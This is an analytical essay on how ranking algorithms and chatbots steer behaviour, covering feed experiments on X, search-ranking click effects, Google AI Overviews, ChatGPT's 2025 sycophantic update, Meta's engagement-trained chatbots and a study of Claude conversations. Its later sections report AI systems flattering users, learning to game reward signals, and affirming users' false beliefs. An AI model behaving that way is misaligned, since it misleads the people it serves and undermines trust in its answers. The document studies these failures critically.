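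Another possible explanation is that the two groups of X users differed to begin with. The algorithmic feed was the default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could explain it. Randomly assigning feeds to people who had just joined would be a better test, because none of them would have chosen a feed or built up a list of accounts to follow.

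If the followed accounts are the explanation, the basic theory of performative prediction does not fit this case, because the same chronological feed would have different effects depending on which feed came before it. A platform that tested its influence by switching the algorithm off for a few weeks could wrongly conclude that it had none.

Comparing whole feeds can also hide the effect of one kind of post. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and others, who used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's algorithmic feed. This changed how people felt about the opposing party, although switching the entire algorithm on or off had not. Because the researchers chose which posts to move, the result shows that ranking can alter partisan hostility, but not that X's own ranking has done so.

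### How far a search engine can move clicks

*Performative power* measures how much a platform could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, give the definition as

PP = max over a of (1/n) Σ E|z(a₀) − z(a)|.

Here a₀ is what the platform does now, a is an alternative it could adopt, and z is the outcome for one of n people or searches. For a search engine, z might be 1 if the user clicks on a particular result and 0 otherwise. Performative power is the largest average change in clicks that any available rearrangement of the results could cause. Its value depends on which alternatives and which outcome the investigator chooses.

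An experiment can show the results of each search in only one arrangement, so it measures the change in total clicks instead of the change in each person's behavior. If a new arrangement leads ten people to click on a result they would have skipped, and ten others to skip a result they would have clicked, the total stays the same although twenty people behaved differently. The measured change is therefore a lower bound on performative power.

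To measure it, the researchers wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them. More than 80 people used it over five months, making about 57,000 ordinary searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, on searches where Google normally shows them, the reduction was 66%. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but there were too few Bing searches to measure it precisely.

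If the top result normally gets 40 clicks per 100 searches, a 42% reduction means it loses about 17 of them, so performative power is at least 0.17. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the order would make no difference if stable preferences alone determined what people clicked. They had in mind the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping services while giving its own a prominent place, which the EU's highest court upheld in 2024. The experiment shows how much traffic such changes can redirect, which is useful evidence in a case of this kind, but it provides no evidence about how Google trains its ranking.

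If a search engine learned from raw clicks, the order of its results would distort what it learned. Of two equally good results, the top one would get far more clicks, and a model that treated clicks as a measure of quality would keep it there. Researchers have developed many ways to correct click data for position. The same effect illustrates the difference between learning people's behavior and steering it, because a search engine could make its click predictions come true more often by putting the predicted result first.

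### Answers that replace clicks

Google now also places summaries written by a language model, called AI Overviews, on many results pages. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, report preliminary results from 1,065 people in the United States who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. In both groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure. The table counts clicks to outside websites, leaving out advertisements:

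| Type of search | Measure | Summaries shown | Summaries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | Clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced a summary | Searches without a click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no summary | Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google produced no summary | Searches without a click | 50% | 47% |

The summaries reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. On other searches, where the extension changed nothing, the differences were small and not significant, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the reduction. About 42% of searches produced a summary, and people searched about as often with summaries as without. Total clicks to outside websites therefore fell by roughly 15%.

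The summary's position also mattered. When it was at the top of the page, people made 0.32 clicks per search with it and 0.60 without it. When it was lower down, they made 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Google decides where each summary goes, so the lower ones may have appeared for different kinds of question, but the pattern fits the finding that people mostly click on whatever comes first.

Removing the summaries did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. But satisfaction ratings don't measure whether people got correct answers, and people might have clicked less because they found what they needed sooner.

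A summary also changes what a missing click means. A ranking model trained on older data might treat a search without a click as a failure, even when the summary satisfied the person. The company's change to its own page would then have made the response model wrong, much as a new government policy can invalidate the estimates it was based on.

For a third group, the extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many of these participants uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. The rest clicked on far fewer outside websites, but they were probably the people who liked AI Mode best, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how others would react.

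### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

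The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable replies.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply at 8 and a flattering one at 6, while users' ratings score them at 5 and 9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the candid reply earns 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w. Training favours candour while w is below one third and flattery above it. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore switch training from favouring candour to favouring flattery, even with no change in users' opinions.

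OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the sycophantic update. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the product. These measures resemble the signal OpenAI had added to training, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well on them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. The company has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when the test results are good.

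OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which would be a problem even if the feedback was sincere. This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of user ratings. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

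### Chatbots optimized for engagement

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed record of training on predicted reactions. It describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. For each version, the team trained networks called *reward models* to score possible replies, mainly using paid reviewers' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Other networks predicted what users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team used these scores to train the chatbot, then compared it with the previous version for a week on randomly chosen users.

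Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, the average share of periods in which a person used the product, and 19.4% in depth, the amount of activity among those who used it. Depth could also rise if the least interested users left, so breadth is a useful check on it.

Version 12 of the chatbot learned to satisfy one model of what people like without becoming more engaging. A reward model trained on users' conversations preferred its replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But among real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, preferred the new replies only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues now treat a score above 65% as a warning.

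The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched reviewers' choices 72.5% of the time on its own latest batch of conversations, but only 57.2% on the next batch, in October. Guessing would have scored 50%. In a live test, training on conversations with the latest chatbot instead of earlier ones raised depth by 10.6%. This may help explain why Cursor retrains its coding model as often as every five hours.

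Nie and colleagues found that people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, and seldom gave one to a clarifying question. A network that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured flattery and long answers. The team decided such predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help select training examples. Their findings offer a plausible mechanism for what happened to ChatGPT.

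The earlier Meta work on "Love" reactions shows why accuracy before training is little protection. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that the predicted rate of these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate across ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn the reactions. When the researchers used the prediction as a reward, they got more reactions but a worse assistant:

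| Weight on predicted reactions | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a "Love" reaction, which explains why the chatbot learned to say needless goodbyes. Only about one message in a thousand originally received a "Love" reaction, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages. The drop in helpfulness affected many more conversations than the extra reactions did.

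None of these measures shows whether people benefited, and some ways of prolonging a conversation are probably bad for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have prompted such messages. Still, a chatbot rewarded for every further reply could learn to produce them.

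Other goals lead to different behaviour. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), developers trained a conversational system on behavioural signals and tested it for three weeks with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while total time in conversation stayed the same and sessions became 19% shorter. Returning is only a rough sign of benefit, because people also return to products they wish they used less.

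### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. They consider a person *disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Disempowerment overlaps with manipulation, but the AI doesn't need to have a goal or hide anything. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to write every message to a partner may end up acting against their own values without any pressure from the chatbot.

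A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three problems. A program grouped and summarized similar cases, which let the researchers study patterns without reading private conversations.

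| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An overall average would hide most of the problem, just as average ratings hid the targeting of vulnerable users in simulations.

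Users, rather than Claude, usually introduced the false belief. A user would suggest that someone was watching them or that they had a divine mission, Claude would agree emphatically, and the user would build on the answer. For moral judgements and decisions, users usually asked Claude outright what to think or do, and few pushed back. Some later wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

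Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, since many of them had already expressed regret. A system trained on such ratings would learn to avoid harm that users notice during the conversation, but it could also learn to cause harm that goes unnoticed at the time.

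The researchers then tested whether a reward model built for training would have this effect. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected replies with a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so the reward model neither showed the bias found in users' ratings nor corrected the problem.

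The rates are uncertain because severe cases are rare. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, this measure counts the two as agreeing even if the model chose "severe" and the human chose "moderate". If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The study could also miss real cases, because people may act on bad advice and never return to mention it, or never realize that anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

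Users choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the ratings don't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. In the rated conversations, signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, roughly when Anthropic released new Claude models. But the people giving ratings may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to different models and follow them across many conversations.
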